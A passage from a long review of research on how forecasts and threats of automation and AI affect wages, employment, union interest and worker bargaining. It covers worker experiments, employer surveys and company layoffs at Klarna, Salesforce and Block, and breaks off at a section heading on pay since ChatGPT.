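In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the chance that computers would take over each of 702 occupations by about 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues compared these estimates with what happened in 301 large US occupations from 2005 to 2019. They found that employment in an occupation rated certain to be computerized grew 3.5% a year more slowly than in one rated as having no risk, while weekly earnings grew 0.37% a year faster. Over 14 years, the difference in earnings adds up to about 5%. Workers' average age also rose by almost a year more in the riskier occupation.

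Some of these occupations had probably already lost work to computers. When the researchers kept only those that had grown between 2005 and 2013, the earnings advantage shrank to 0.21% a year but remained statistically significant. A fall in employers' demand would normally reduce both employment and pay, so rising pay suggests workers were avoiding these occupations.

Arnoud reached the opposite conclusion about pay from Cavounidis and colleagues, although both studies used the same national survey and each used an index of how easily machines could do a job. Such an index cannot settle the question by itself, because exposed jobs differ from others in ways that change over time. Many jobs that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk are low-paid, such as cashier and fast-food work, and several US states raised their minimum wages substantially after 2013. These increases could have raised pay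 in those jobs even if nobody was worried about automation. The earnings advantage was larger after 2013, at 1.1% a year across all 301 occupations. That could reflect growing anticipation of automation, but the minimum-wage increases could also explain it.

The study began with truck drivers, who may one day lose their jobs to self-driving trucks. The evidence on their pay and numbers is so mixed that the 2024 version leaves it out. NBER reports that drivers' relative pay was near its peak in mid-2022, possibly because of the pandemic. The evidence on age is clearer. Between 2005–06 and 2015–18, men aged 30 to 45 became much less likely to take up truck driving, compared with similar occupations at little risk of automation. Most older groups became more likely to do so, and drivers in their late 40s and early 50s became more likely to stay.

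### Newcomers and incumbents

The results may differ partly because the groups of workers had different options for responding to the threat. In the example of the job that pays 50, a newcomer who could earn 50 elsewhere loses nothing by refusing it, so the employer has to make up for the added risk. A claims handler with 15 years at one insurer may know its systems perfectly but be able to earn only 40 elsewhere. That handler has a rent of 10, and the insurer can take some of it without causing the handler to leave. The same forecast could therefore raise starting pay and lower the pay of experienced staff. Both changes would reduce the return to experience, as Arnoud found, although Arnoud's result does not show that starting pay rose.

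Experienced workers may still share in the newcomers' gain if their employer pays everyone the same rate. Cavounidis and colleagues found that after 2005, earnings also grew faster in threatened occupations among people who stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next. Experienced workers lose this protection if the employer stops hiring. An insurer that plans not to replace the claims handlers who leave doesn't need to attract new ones, so it can bargain harder with those who remain.

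The effect on pay may also depend on timing, because a threat can affect the next pay round, whereas a shortage of new workers takes years to develop. Teamsters had probably been expecting trucks since about 1910, but their relative pay did not rise until seven years later. A forecast of AI automation might therefore lower pay at first and raise it later, if the technology takes long enough to arrive.

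Of the people exposed to AI, students deciding whether to train as translators or programmers most resemble the young men who chose not to drive horses. They can choose another career, so employers that still need recruits may have to pay them more. The argument for higher pay is strongest in occupations with long training, such as radiology, where a hospital may need new doctors for years before software could replace them. A middle-aged claims handler with knowledge specific to one company, or a back-office clerk in a town with one large employer, is closer to the routine workers in Byambasuren's East German districts. An experienced programmer whose skills are useful in many industries fits neither group, because that person can leave without losing much and so has little rent at risk.

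Older workers who expect to retire before AI can do their job may do well if they keep their positions, as some older teamsters did. Those who have to leave will probably find it harder than younger workers to move into the new work. Among teamsters who left in the 1920s, 13% of men aged 26 to 35 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5% of those aged 56 to 65. A quarter of the older group became general labourers.

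The number of young workers in an occupation may fall because young people are avoiding it or because employers have stopped hiring them. Pay should rise in the first case and stagnate or fall in the second, so researchers studying employment since ChatGPT need to look at wages as well to tell which is happening.

### Would employers really automate?

Incumbent workers should concede to a threat of automation only if their employer might carry it out. The best evidence that some employers would do so comes from minimum wages, which raise labour costs for reasons unrelated to any one firm's plans. *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a working paper on this by Erik Brynjolfsson and four co-authors. They followed about 240,000 US manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2021 and used customs records to see when each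 firm first imported an industrial robot.

A 10% higher minimum wage was associated with a roughly 8% higher likelihood that a firm would adopt robots. States with high minimum wages differ from others in many ways, but a comparison of firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border gave almost the same result, 8.4%. According to Lichtenberg, studies in Turkey, China and Germany also found that some manufacturers adopted more robots after minimum wages rose. In Germany, plants with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs were the most likely to do so.

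These results support the assumption behind right-to-manage bargaining that a higher wage can lead an employer to replace workers, but they also suggest that few employers would do so. The 8% increase is relative to the usual rate of adoption, so if 20 of every 1,000 firms would have bought robots anyway, a 10% higher minimum wage would raise the number to about 22. A union that wins a 10% raise at a typical factory would therefore add little to the risk of automation. But at a factory where a robot is already nearly worth buying, the same raise could lead the employer to buy it, so workers there have good reason to take a warning about automation seriously.

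The comparison with a union raise is imperfect, because a minimum wage also raises costs for a firm's local competitors. A firm that has to raise pay alone can't pass the cost on to customers as easily, so it may be quicker to automate. Wages could also affect the adoption of AI more than the adoption of robots. A factory robot needs installation and a redesigned production line, while an insurer might subscribe to claims software for a year and cancel it if it fails. But software that is cheap enough to try may be worth buying even if claims handlers accept a lower raise, in which case they would gain nothing by accepting it.

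## Experiments and surveys: what workers do when told their job may be automated

The robots and trucks in the previous studies were already in use somewhere, so they could have changed pay through real competition as well as through fear. An experiment can isolate the effect of fear. Researchers take a large group of workers, tell a random selection of them how automatable their job is, and then ask everyone about their plans. The workers who were told and those who weren't are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their answers must come from the information.

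Suppose researchers send half of the insurer's 200 claims handlers a letter saying that software could do 60% of their tasks. The letter doesn't change what the insurer would earn without them or what other insurers pay. If those handlers plan to ask for smaller raises than their colleagues, the difference must come from their beliefs. Such an experiment therefore tests only fear, one of the four channels through which a threat can affect pay. It also leaves out the employer, and workers may react differently to the same figure when it comes from a manager who gains if they believe it.

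### More interest in unions

Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 American workers and job seekers aged 24 to 54 in the spring of 2022. On average, respondents put their chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, because of automation within ten years at 35%. Golin and Rauh then told about half of them the average answer that people in the same occupation had given in a 2020 survey. Some heard that the figure came from Oxford economists and others that it came from people in similar jobs, but the stated source made little difference.

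The information was bad news for some people and good news for others. Someone who had put the risk at 20% and learned that the average was 45% received 25 points of bad news. Golin and Rauh estimated that 100 points of bad news would raise a person's stated likelihood of joining a union, or staying in one, by 6.6 percentage points, so 25 points would raise it by about 1.7. Good news had no effect. The likelihood rose by 9.3 points among people who learned that the risk was at least 50 points higher than they had thought, and by 2.8 points among those who received milder bad news.

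Telling workers that their jobs might be automated did not change their plans to retrain or switch occupations. Yet among workers who received no information, the more frightened ones were much more likely to plan both. Perhaps they already disliked their jobs or had weak prospects, which made them both afraid and eager to leave. Surveys that only compare frightened workers with calm ones can therefore overstate how much fear changes workers' plans.

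The union result is only suggestive, because Golin and Rauh examined 20 outcomes and at least one could easily have changed by chance. When they combined union plans with retraining and switching in a single index, the index did not change. But union plans responded more strongly to worse news, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

If the effect in Golin and Rauh's experiment is real, it seems to conflict with Bronfenbrenner's surveys, in which unions lost more often when employers threatened to close the plant, and with the decline in Danish union membership as offshoring became easier. The difference may lie in what people believed a union would do. Nobody in the experiment suggested that joining a union would make automation more likely, whereas an employer fighting a union campaign has an incentive to suggest it. A worker who wants a union's protection after reading a statistic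 about automation may still vote against the union if a supervisor says it would make automation more likely.

### More willingness to train, and to give up pay for it

A German experiment relates more directly to wages. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) surveyed 3,012 employed people in May and June 2022. They measured each occupation's exposure to automation as the share of its core tasks that existing machines could do, using the German employment agency's research data. About two-thirds of respondents underestimated that share for their own occupation. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of respondents the correct figure.

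| | Average without the information, all workers | Change with the information, all workers | Change in occupations where machines could do at least half the core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own job's core tasks believed automatable | 26.8% | +5.1 points | +12.9 points |
| Stated likelihood of further training within two years | 40.7% | +2.3 points | +4.6 points |
| Stated likelihood of retraining for another occupation | 27.1% | +3.4 points | +5.2 points |
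| Share of pay they would give up while training | 9.6% | +1.3 points | +2.6 points |

The last row is the closest any of these experiments comes to a pay concession. Lergetporer and colleagues asked workers about a course outside the company lasting at least 120 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. After receiving the information, a claims handler earning $800 a week in a highly automatable occupation would give up about $60 more over those three weeks. But the handler would be paying for new skills, which might later raise their pay. The researchers did not ask whether workers would accept $60 less for the same work.

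The information had no detectable effect on whether people said they expected a higher wage in the future. This is weak evidence against a threat effect, because the question was too coarse to detect one of typical size. A worker who had expected a 4% raise and now expects 2% would still agree that their wage will rise.

The other answers suggest why fear might not lower wage demands much. People in highly automatable occupations became more likely to think that their job would disappear within a few years, but no more likely to expect unemployment. If they believed they could find other work, they had less reason to make concessions to keep their current job. They may have expected worse work, however. The occupations they said they would retrain for paid about 3% less than those named by similar workers who had not received the information. That difference is only marginally significant,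 and the researchers had not planned the comparison.

The information changed German workers' plans to retrain but not Americans'. This may be because the Germans learned what share of their tasks machines could do, which leaves room for adapting, while the Americans learned a probability of losing their job. The German question about training also covered only the next two years, compared with ten in the American survey. Employers may respond as the German workers did. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment on how employers plan for AI in white-collar work, information about automation raised the share of firms planning further staff training by about 5 percentage points, from 76%.

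Both worker experiments probably understate the effect that years of news could have. German workers who weren't given the information estimated the automatable share of their own job at about 25 percentage points below the official figure for their occupation. Reading that figure closed little more than a quarter of the gap. If Americans changed their beliefs as little, fully accepting the information could affect their union plans three or four times as much as Golin and Rauh measured. Both surveys also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when a warning about automation was easier to dismiss.

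Reassurance seems to change workers' plans less than bad news does. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found in *The End of Work Feels Near* that scientific information about the likely effects of automation reduced people's concerns in the United States and Germany. But Lergetporer and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the research, report that people did not change what they planned to do at work after learning that automation had not reduced total employment. Epstein suggests that a threat might hurt workers only because they wrongly believe it. Even then, better information might calm them without making them bargain any harder.

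### Effects on political attitudes

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether people who feel threatened at work also look to the government for protection, and found little change in their views. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that making people more aware of workplace automation did not reduce opposition to globalization or increase support for policies that would prepare workers for automation. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs.

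Golin and Rauh found that people who received very bad news wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher, and that their overall support for redistribution rose moderately, by about a third of a standard deviation. One explanation is that the news was about their own occupation. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, gave Americans a more general story about automation and found no increase in support for government intervention. Golin and Rauh say this story made people more worried about the economy as a whole but not about their own jobs.

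Personal relevance only partly explains workers' policy views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, describe an experiment by Anelli and co-authors in which workers watched a language model perform the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* similarly reports that people worried about technology tended to favour slowing it down, but showed little sign of wanting more compensation for those who lose out. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had British adults use generative AI. This moved their views on social policy to the left, even though it did not make them feel more at risk.

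Judgements of fairness may matter more for pay than any of these policy views, because workers who resent a threat may work less willingly. Ladreit's respondents did not see automation as particularly unfair and thought firms were justified in automating. If employees feel the same about their own company, managers can raise the subject in pay talks without causing much resentment. But Magistro and Lee-Whiting found in four countries that information about the costs and benefits of automation changed how fair people thought a firm's decision was, though it barely changed their policy preferences.

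All these experiments are weakened by the fact that respondents face no consequences for their answers. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, doubt that what people say when asked to imagine losing their jobs to AI predicts what they will do. They point to Andrew Yang, who built a 2020 presidential campaign around technological unemployment and attracted little support.

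Battiston and colleagues measured the gap between what people said they would do and what they did. In late 2024 they showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign an online petition on the subject. When they were given a link to it, about 3% signed.

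If intentions to join a union shrank in the same proportion, the 9.3-point increase among Americans who received very bad news would fall to less than 1 point. Joining a union has larger benefits than signing a petition, so more people might follow through, but it also takes more effort and can anger an employer.

### Bargaining experiments with a machine in reserve

A better test would have people negotiate a real payment while one side can use a machine if they fail to agree. No published experiment seems to have done this with wages. In the closest laboratory work, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people played a three-stage game of alternating offers against an AI. The AI was the other negotiator, rather than the employer's alternative to a deal.

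The missing experiment would be simple to build from the example in the section on bargaining theory. Pairs of volunteers would bargain over a wage as employer and worker, and a random half of the employers would have the machine worth 10 as an alternative. Under Nash's formula the machine should lower the wage, but under the outside-option principle it should not. To measure fear separately, the researchers could describe the same alternative as an AI system to some pairs and as a temporary worker to others. If the wage were lower with the AI system, the alternative's value could not explain the difference, because it would be the same in both groups.

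An experiment in India comes closer to a real workplace. *The Price of Obsolescence* (Chhina and K, 2026), registered in August 2026, sets out a plan to ask factory workers around Delhi how much extra daily pay they would need to record their work from their own point of view. The researchers tell a random selection of the workers that the recordings will train a machine that could replace them. Each worker names one price for their own employer and another for an outside research organization, so the difference will show how the employment relationship affects what people feel able to ask for. The threat of automation might raise the price of labour in this setting, because the employer cannot build the machine without the workers' help. The registration contains no results.

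Workers seem to recognize this source of leverage. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) ran a large online experiment and found that full-time American workers held back expertise when they learned that workplace data could train AI to copy it. In a poll reported in Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026), 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as their reason for holding back. This fits the experiment, but polls that ask people to explain their own behaviour are much weaker evidence.

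Withholding data from the employer works only if colleagues do the same. Cullen and colleagues show in a model that one worker's data can strengthen the firm's bargaining position against all the others. Suppose one handler's recorded knowledge would let the insurer pay each of its 200 handlers 5 less, saving 1,000 in total. The insurer could offer any handler 50 for the recordings. The seller would gain 45 after the pay cut, while each of the others would lose 5. A handler who expects somebody to sell would therefore rather be the seller. Workers in the model avoid this outcome by owning their data collectively, so they have a reason to organize before the company starts recording.

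### Surveys of fear and pay demands

The New York Fed surveyed about 1,300 American household heads for Boston Fed researchers in December 2024 and December 2025. *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) reports that the share of workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%. Many more, 60%, expected AI-related layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. This gap matters for wages because workers who feel safe in their own jobs may still expect other employers to stop hiring, and so may be less confident of getting a rival offer.

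Other surveys also suggest that most workers don't feel personally threatened. In the Philadelphia Fed survey described in *It's You, Not Me* (Akana 2026), respondents on balance disagreed that AI was affecting their own job. Survey results are less consistent on who is most afraid. Bracha and colleagues found the greatest concern among people with doctorates and professional degrees. An Ipsos poll for Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, found that 10% of workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners. Bracha and colleagues' findings deserve more weight because an advocacy group has an interest in its results, but the two surveys also used different questions.

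Bracha and colleagues asked workers whether AI had made them more likely to ask for a raise. Among those who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive, an estimated 14% were more likely to ask, compared with 3.1% of those who neither agreed nor disagreed. The second group also had the largest share worried about losing their job, at 21%, compared with 6% of the first group. The researchers suggest that worried workers felt they had little negotiating power.

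That interpretation is plausible, but the data fit others equally well. People who feel more productive have a good argument for a raise whether or not they are afraid. Workers who strongly disagreed that AI had helped them were almost as unworried as the most productive group, yet they also rarely planned to ask for more pay, so feeling safe was evidently not enough to make people ask. The question also cannot directly measure a threat effect, because workers discouraged from asking by AI would give the same answer as workers it had not affected.

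Fear could also weaken workers' bargaining position if it leads them to save less, since they would have less money to live on during a strike or a job search. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), which summarizes a companion study, reports that workers worried about AI were more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings. Economists would normally expect people who fear losing their jobs to save more. The researchers suspect that many of the worried workers were already short of money. If so, financial trouble may explain both the fear and the low saving.

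There is less evidence on whether fear makes people reluctant to quit. Bracha and colleagues classify considering other opportunities while feeling unable to adapt to AI as a negative job outcome, but they do not report whether frightened workers are less willing to leave. In the experiments, bad news did not affect Americans' plans to change occupation, and it made Germans more willing to retrain for a new one. Neither result suggests that fear keeps people in their jobs, although changing occupation is a bigger step than changing employer. Records of actual job changes since ChatGPT's release are better evidence.

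The threat of automation might make a worker ask for less individually but more as part of a group. A claims handler who fears being singled out may skip a request for a raise and still sign a union card, because a union spreads the risk across the whole department. The handler can drop the request today, but for most American workers, winning a union election and then a first contract typically takes more than a year. A forecast of automation could therefore lower one or two annual raises before a union could win them back, even if the threat eventually made the union stronger.

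## Employer surveys and announcements: do job cuts come before productivity gains?

Employers hear the same automation forecasts as their workers, and some stop hiring or dismiss people before they have software that can do the work. These decisions go further than a threat because jobs disappear, but the employer is still acting on a forecast. Survey results differ widely on how many employers have done this and on whether job cuts or productivity gains come first.

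### How many employers cut jobs early

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport of Babson College and Laks Srinivasan of the Return on AI Institute surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. They concluded in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026) that employers were reducing staff because of what AI might soon do. According to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, 60% had cut jobs in anticipation of AI. According to the study's press release, nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring for the same reason, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put in place.

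Davenport and Srinivasan say that job cuts in anticipation of AI are thirty times as common as cuts from its actual use, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 60% figure for anticipatory cuts includes small cuts and apparently some that companies had only planned, while the 2% figure for cuts from actual use counts only large cuts that had already happened. Small cuts made after a company started using AI appear in neither figure.

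In a much larger survey from the same winter, more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks on the survey, *Firm Data on AI*, which covered nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

The two surveys reached different kinds of firms. About 31% of the firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey did not use AI, while 90% of Davenport and Srinivasan's organizations said they were already getting value from it. Also, an executive who froze hiring because of a forecast about AI might truthfully say that AI itself had changed nothing. These two factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

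Other surveys of employers mostly fall near the lower figure. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics (2025) reports that about 12% of service firms using AI in its region had hired fewer people because of it in the previous six months. But Gartner, a research firm, found that about 80% of companies already piloting AI to run parts of their business had reduced staff, whether or not the technology was producing a return (Fortune, 2026). Early cuts therefore seem common among companies investing heavily in AI and unusual elsewhere.

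Many hiring freezes are also tentative. A Gartner analyst told CFO Brew that companies keep the money for a job in the budget and decide each month whether to fill the job. Such a freeze is easy to reverse, so an employer can start one with little evidence.

A hiring freeze does not necessarily help the employer in pay talks. Suppose the insurer stops replacing claims handlers who leave. The overtime that used to cover for one missing handler now covers the vacancies, so the insurer's outside option falls from $100 a week to $60, and an even split raises the wage from $800 to $820. If other insurers freeze hiring too, the handler's outside option might fall from $700 to $640, and the wage would be $790. The wage would have been $770 if the insurer had kept its own department fully staffed while its competitors froze hiring, so an employer that cuts before the software works gives up part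 of its advantage.

### What finance chiefs reported

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues from Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond surveyed 734 financial executives at American companies in late 2025. They asked how much AI had changed each company's results that year and what the executives expected in 2026. The executives answered in ranges such as "1 to 5%," which the researchers converted into averages.

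| Change attributed to AI | Large firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2026 (expected) | Small firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.01% | −0.70% | −0.01% | +0.08% |
| Labour cost per worker | −0.03% | −0.28% | −0.06% | −0.36% |
| Revenue | +1.04% | +1.83% | +0.54% | +1.82% |
| Output per worker, as executives perceived it | +2.10% | +3.06% | +1.67% | +2.97% |

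In 2025, the average firm saw a small productivity gain and lost almost no jobs, whereas Davenport and Srinivasan describe job cuts coming first. Large firms, those with at least 500 employees, expected to start cutting jobs in 2026. When the researchers weighted the answers to represent the whole economy, the expected loss for 2026 was about 502,000 jobs, or less than 0.4% of the total, with a margin of error from 262,000 to 741,000. More than half of the expected losses were in high-skill services.

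News coverage made these plans sound more drastic. Fortune (2026) reported that 44% of firms planned some AI-related job cuts and that the 502,000 was nine times the 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025. In the paper, the 44% are executives who named at least one role or responsibility that AI would replace, and some of them may intend to give the affected employees other work. The 502,000 is a net change in employment that can include jobs left unfilled, so it can't be compared directly with a count of layoffs.

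Executives believed that AI had raised output per worker by roughly 2% in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the gain implied by the same executives' answers on revenue and employment, and got only 0.6%. For 2026 the implied gain rises to 1.8%, close to what executives thought they had achieved in 2025. The researchers suggest that revenue lags behind improvements in the work, as it did with earlier technologies. Executives may also overrate a tool they have just bought. Both figures depend on executives' judgement of what AI caused, so neither is a measured productivity gain.

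Another weakness of the implied figure is that cutting jobs can raise it even if AI contributes nothing. If the insurer dismisses 10 of its 200 claims handlers and the others work unpaid overtime to keep revenue the same, revenue per employee rises by about 5%. If the insurer then credited AI with the change, it would report a productivity gain that came entirely from longer hours.

Job cuts and productivity gains also tended to occur at different firms. Productivity rose most at firms whose executives had bought AI to develop products or reach customers. Employment fell more at firms that emphasized efficiency and lower labour costs, but a focus on labour costs was not reliably associated with higher productivity. Layoffs attributed to AI are therefore poor evidence that it has made a firm more productive.

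Executives expected AI to reduce labour costs per worker by about 0.3% in 2026, or roughly $2.50 a week for a claims handler earning $800. That reduction could equally come from smaller raises, less overtime or a cheaper mix of staff.

Company accounts show no consistent gain either. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that those using AI more deeply did not always earn more revenue per employee, possibly because firms with less productive staff find AI more attractive. That would hide a real improvement.

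### Employers predict more cuts than they make

In 2025, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount within a year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, but 39% expected one in the following year, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). The New York Fed found the same pattern among service firms. A similar share had predicted layoffs a year earlier, but very few firms made them.

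Forecasts also depend heavily on the question. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy KPMG of 100 chief executives at American companies with revenue above $500 million. Only 9% planned to cut jobs because of AI in 2026, while 55% planned to hire more and 36% expected no change. Gizmodo's *99% of CEOs Expect AI-Driven Layoffs in the Next Two Years* reports a figure from another consultancy, Mercer. Both results could be accurate, since a company that dismisses 50 clerks and hires 80 engineers has layoffs but a larger workforce. Mercer's figure also covers two years, while KPMG's covers one. In an earlier KPMG survey, 35% of chief executives worldwide planned reductions in some areas over two to five years.

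As with plant-closing threats, workers may learn to discount these predictions. But a mistaken expectation can still affect wage talks even if only the managers hold it. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. Suppose the insurer's managers think software will soon improve their outside option to $160 a week, while the handlers think that option will stay at $100. The managers then consider $770 a fair wage, and the handlers consider $800 fair. They could end up in a dispute instead of the handlers quietly conceding, and the managers might hold firm even if they are wrong about the software.

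### Klarna, Salesforce and Block

In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) recalls that the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later boasted that the company could "do much more with less." Klarna was describing technology it had already adopted, since the assistant was already answering customers, though the figure of 700 was the company's own estimate.

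In 2025, Siemiatkowski acknowledged that the drive to save money had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. It kept the assistant and did not return to its former size. Klarna's workforce roughly halved between 2022 and late 2025, mainly because it did not replace people who left, and the company reported that average pay rose by about 60%. Some of that rise may reflect lower-paid people leaving. Many customer service agents, whose jobs the assistant most directly threatened, worked for outside contractors, so the average would not include their pay.

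Salesforce, an American software company, was also using AI agents before its chief executive, Marc Benioff, discussed job cuts. Benioff said in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads." Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so the remark also advertised its product. The smaller headcount is weak evidence of whether the remaining staff had to accept lower raises.

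Block, another American payments company, is a better example of cutting jobs before productivity gains. In February 2026 it eliminated nearly half of its jobs. According to Harvard Business Review's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, management presented the cuts as a bet on where AI was heading, but also admitted it had hired too many people during the pandemic. Block's share price jumped on the news, which may encourage other companies to describe their cuts the same way.

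Other employers have had to hire again. Careerminds, which sells services for dismissed workers, surveyed employers that had cut jobs because of AI. According to HCAMag, nearly a third had refilled between a quarter and half of the jobs, and another 36% had refilled more than half. Cutting jobs and then refilling them would normally be expensive, but an employer could save money overall if people returned on lower pay. The results HCAMag cites do not cover pay.

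### When AI gets the blame for other cuts

Companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because adopting AI looks better than having overhired. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls this "AI washing" (Tom's Hardware). Fortune (2026) reports that some large layoffs that alarmed workers in early 2026, including 14,000 at Amazon and 1,700 at the chip-equipment maker ASML, appear to have had ordinary causes such as too many layers of management. In a Gallup survey, only 1% of laid-off American workers named AI as the main reason, although they may not know why their employer chose them.

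AI can also cause layoffs without replacing the workers who lose their jobs. Gartner attributed 17% of layoffs in the first half of 2025, and 7% in the second half, to companies cutting older business units to spend more on AI.

Companies are probably less tempted than before to blame AI for job cuts it didn't cause. Axios reports that by August 2026, chief executives had largely stopped boasting about how many workers AI could replace, and 61% of American adults believed AI would leave most people with fewer economic opportunities. Companies that used to exaggerate may now play down AI's role in the cuts it does cause.

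Blaming AI for layoffs can frighten the remaining workers even when the explanation is false. Suppose an insurer dismisses 40 of its 200 claims handlers because it lost a large client. If it blames AI, the remaining 160 may conclude that software will take their jobs too, whereas if they knew the real reason, they might expect their prospects to improve when business does. The layoffs make the threat more convincing at no extra expense to the insurer, which would have dismissed the 40 handlers anyway.

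The remaining handlers can check the explanation for the layoffs, because they know whether software is now settling claims or they are doing their former colleagues' work themselves. Handlers at other insurers know only what they read in the news, so a false explanation may weaken workers' confidence more elsewhere than in the department where the layoffs took place.

### Frightened staff and lower productivity

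Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, studied how staff react to AI layoffs. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, describes an analysis of millions of employees' Glassdoor reviews, along with the financial reports and announcements of American public companies over five years. The analysis covered more than 3,200 firms, according to an interview in the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

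Ma and colleagues found that AI layoffs became more frequent as companies announced more investment in AI, and that some companies cut jobs first to free up money for that investment. Employees were far more negative about AI than about their employers in general, and their harshest complaints were about job security. Their opinion of AI dropped sharply after their company announced AI layoffs. Share prices barely moved on average after these announcements, so the jump in Block's share price was unusual.

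Firms whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive, while managers' optimism on earnings calls had no significant relationship with productivity. Ma infers that fear of job loss is cancelling out the gains that AI could bring. If so, early cuts would delay the gains, which would help explain why cuts come first at some companies. But the link between employees' opinions and productivity is only a correlation. A clumsy AI system would annoy staff and slow them down, and people at a struggling company have other reasons to worry about their jobs.

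If Ma is right, a believable threat lowers productivity even when nobody resigns. Employers may also lose workers. Glassdoor found that workers who viewed AI positively were 47% less likely to apply for other jobs in the month after their review, according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Of those who listed AI as a drawback, 25% also mentioned layoffs. These figures suggest that workers unhappy about AI look for other jobs, though they may find few if other employers have stopped hiring.

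### A threat addressed to nobody in particular

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In January 2026 he warned again of "unusually painful" disruption, in remarks cited in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). Stanford's SIEPR, in *What is really happening to jobs?*, observes that leaders of AI companies often amplify such fears, and says that AI's effect on overall employment so far is probably small. These leaders sell the technology and benefit if employers think it is powerful, but they also see new models before anyone else.

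A forecast like Amodei's, unlike an employer's threat, has no condition attached. A manager who says "we will automate unless costs come down" gives workers a reason to accept a smaller raise. If half of entry-level jobs will disappear whatever anyone does, a concession gains the worker nothing. But any employer can add a condition at its next pay talks, quoting a famous expert instead of making its own prediction. Even without a condition, the forecast could lower pay by making junior claims handlers doubt that other insurers will hire them.

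Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it could still prove right. The finance chiefs expected a far smaller loss, less than 0.4% of jobs in 2026, but their estimate covers jobs of every kind and only one year. They also answered in late 2025, and AI has improved quickly since then. Customer service assistants in 2024 mostly answered questions, while the agents on sale by late 2026 can carry out long office tasks with little supervision. Klarna's retreat might reasonably have led a union to doubt an insurer's threat to automate jobs in 2025, but the same threat may be credible in their next negotiation.

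## Wages and job changes in AI-exposed occupations since ChatGPT

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, pay fell in US occupations where AI could do more of the work, relative to other occupations. Workers in the more exposed occupations also changed employers less often, but there was no clear change in the number of jobs. The threat of automation would produce this pattern if it weakened workers' bargaining position, but so would several other causes.

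### Comparing occupations within the same firm

Azar and colleagues measured exposure with an existing index of what language models can do. They fixed the scores at their level before ChatGPT so that later changes in a job could not affect the scores. They studied industries that mainly handle information, such as software, finance, insurance and professional services.

Azar and colleagues use Bureau of Labor Statistics data on median hourly pay in 431 occupations across 37 industries from 2018 to 2025. They also use records from Revelio, a company that compiles online résumés and professional profiles. These records run to June 2026 and include who changed employers and what their new positions paid. Many of these starting wages are estimates from a model that combines job ads, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey, so they also looked separately at the pay that employers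 stated in their ads.

The analysis of the Revelio data compares occupations within the same firm and year. If an insurer raises starting pay between 2022 and 2026 by 8% for its claims handlers and by 14% for its less exposed building surveyors, the handlers' starting pay falls by about 5% relative to the surveyors'. A bad year for the insurer would hold back both groups, so it can't explain the difference. But the method measures only relative pay, so it would show no effect if fear of AI lowered pay equally in both occupations.

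### Lower pay and fewer moves

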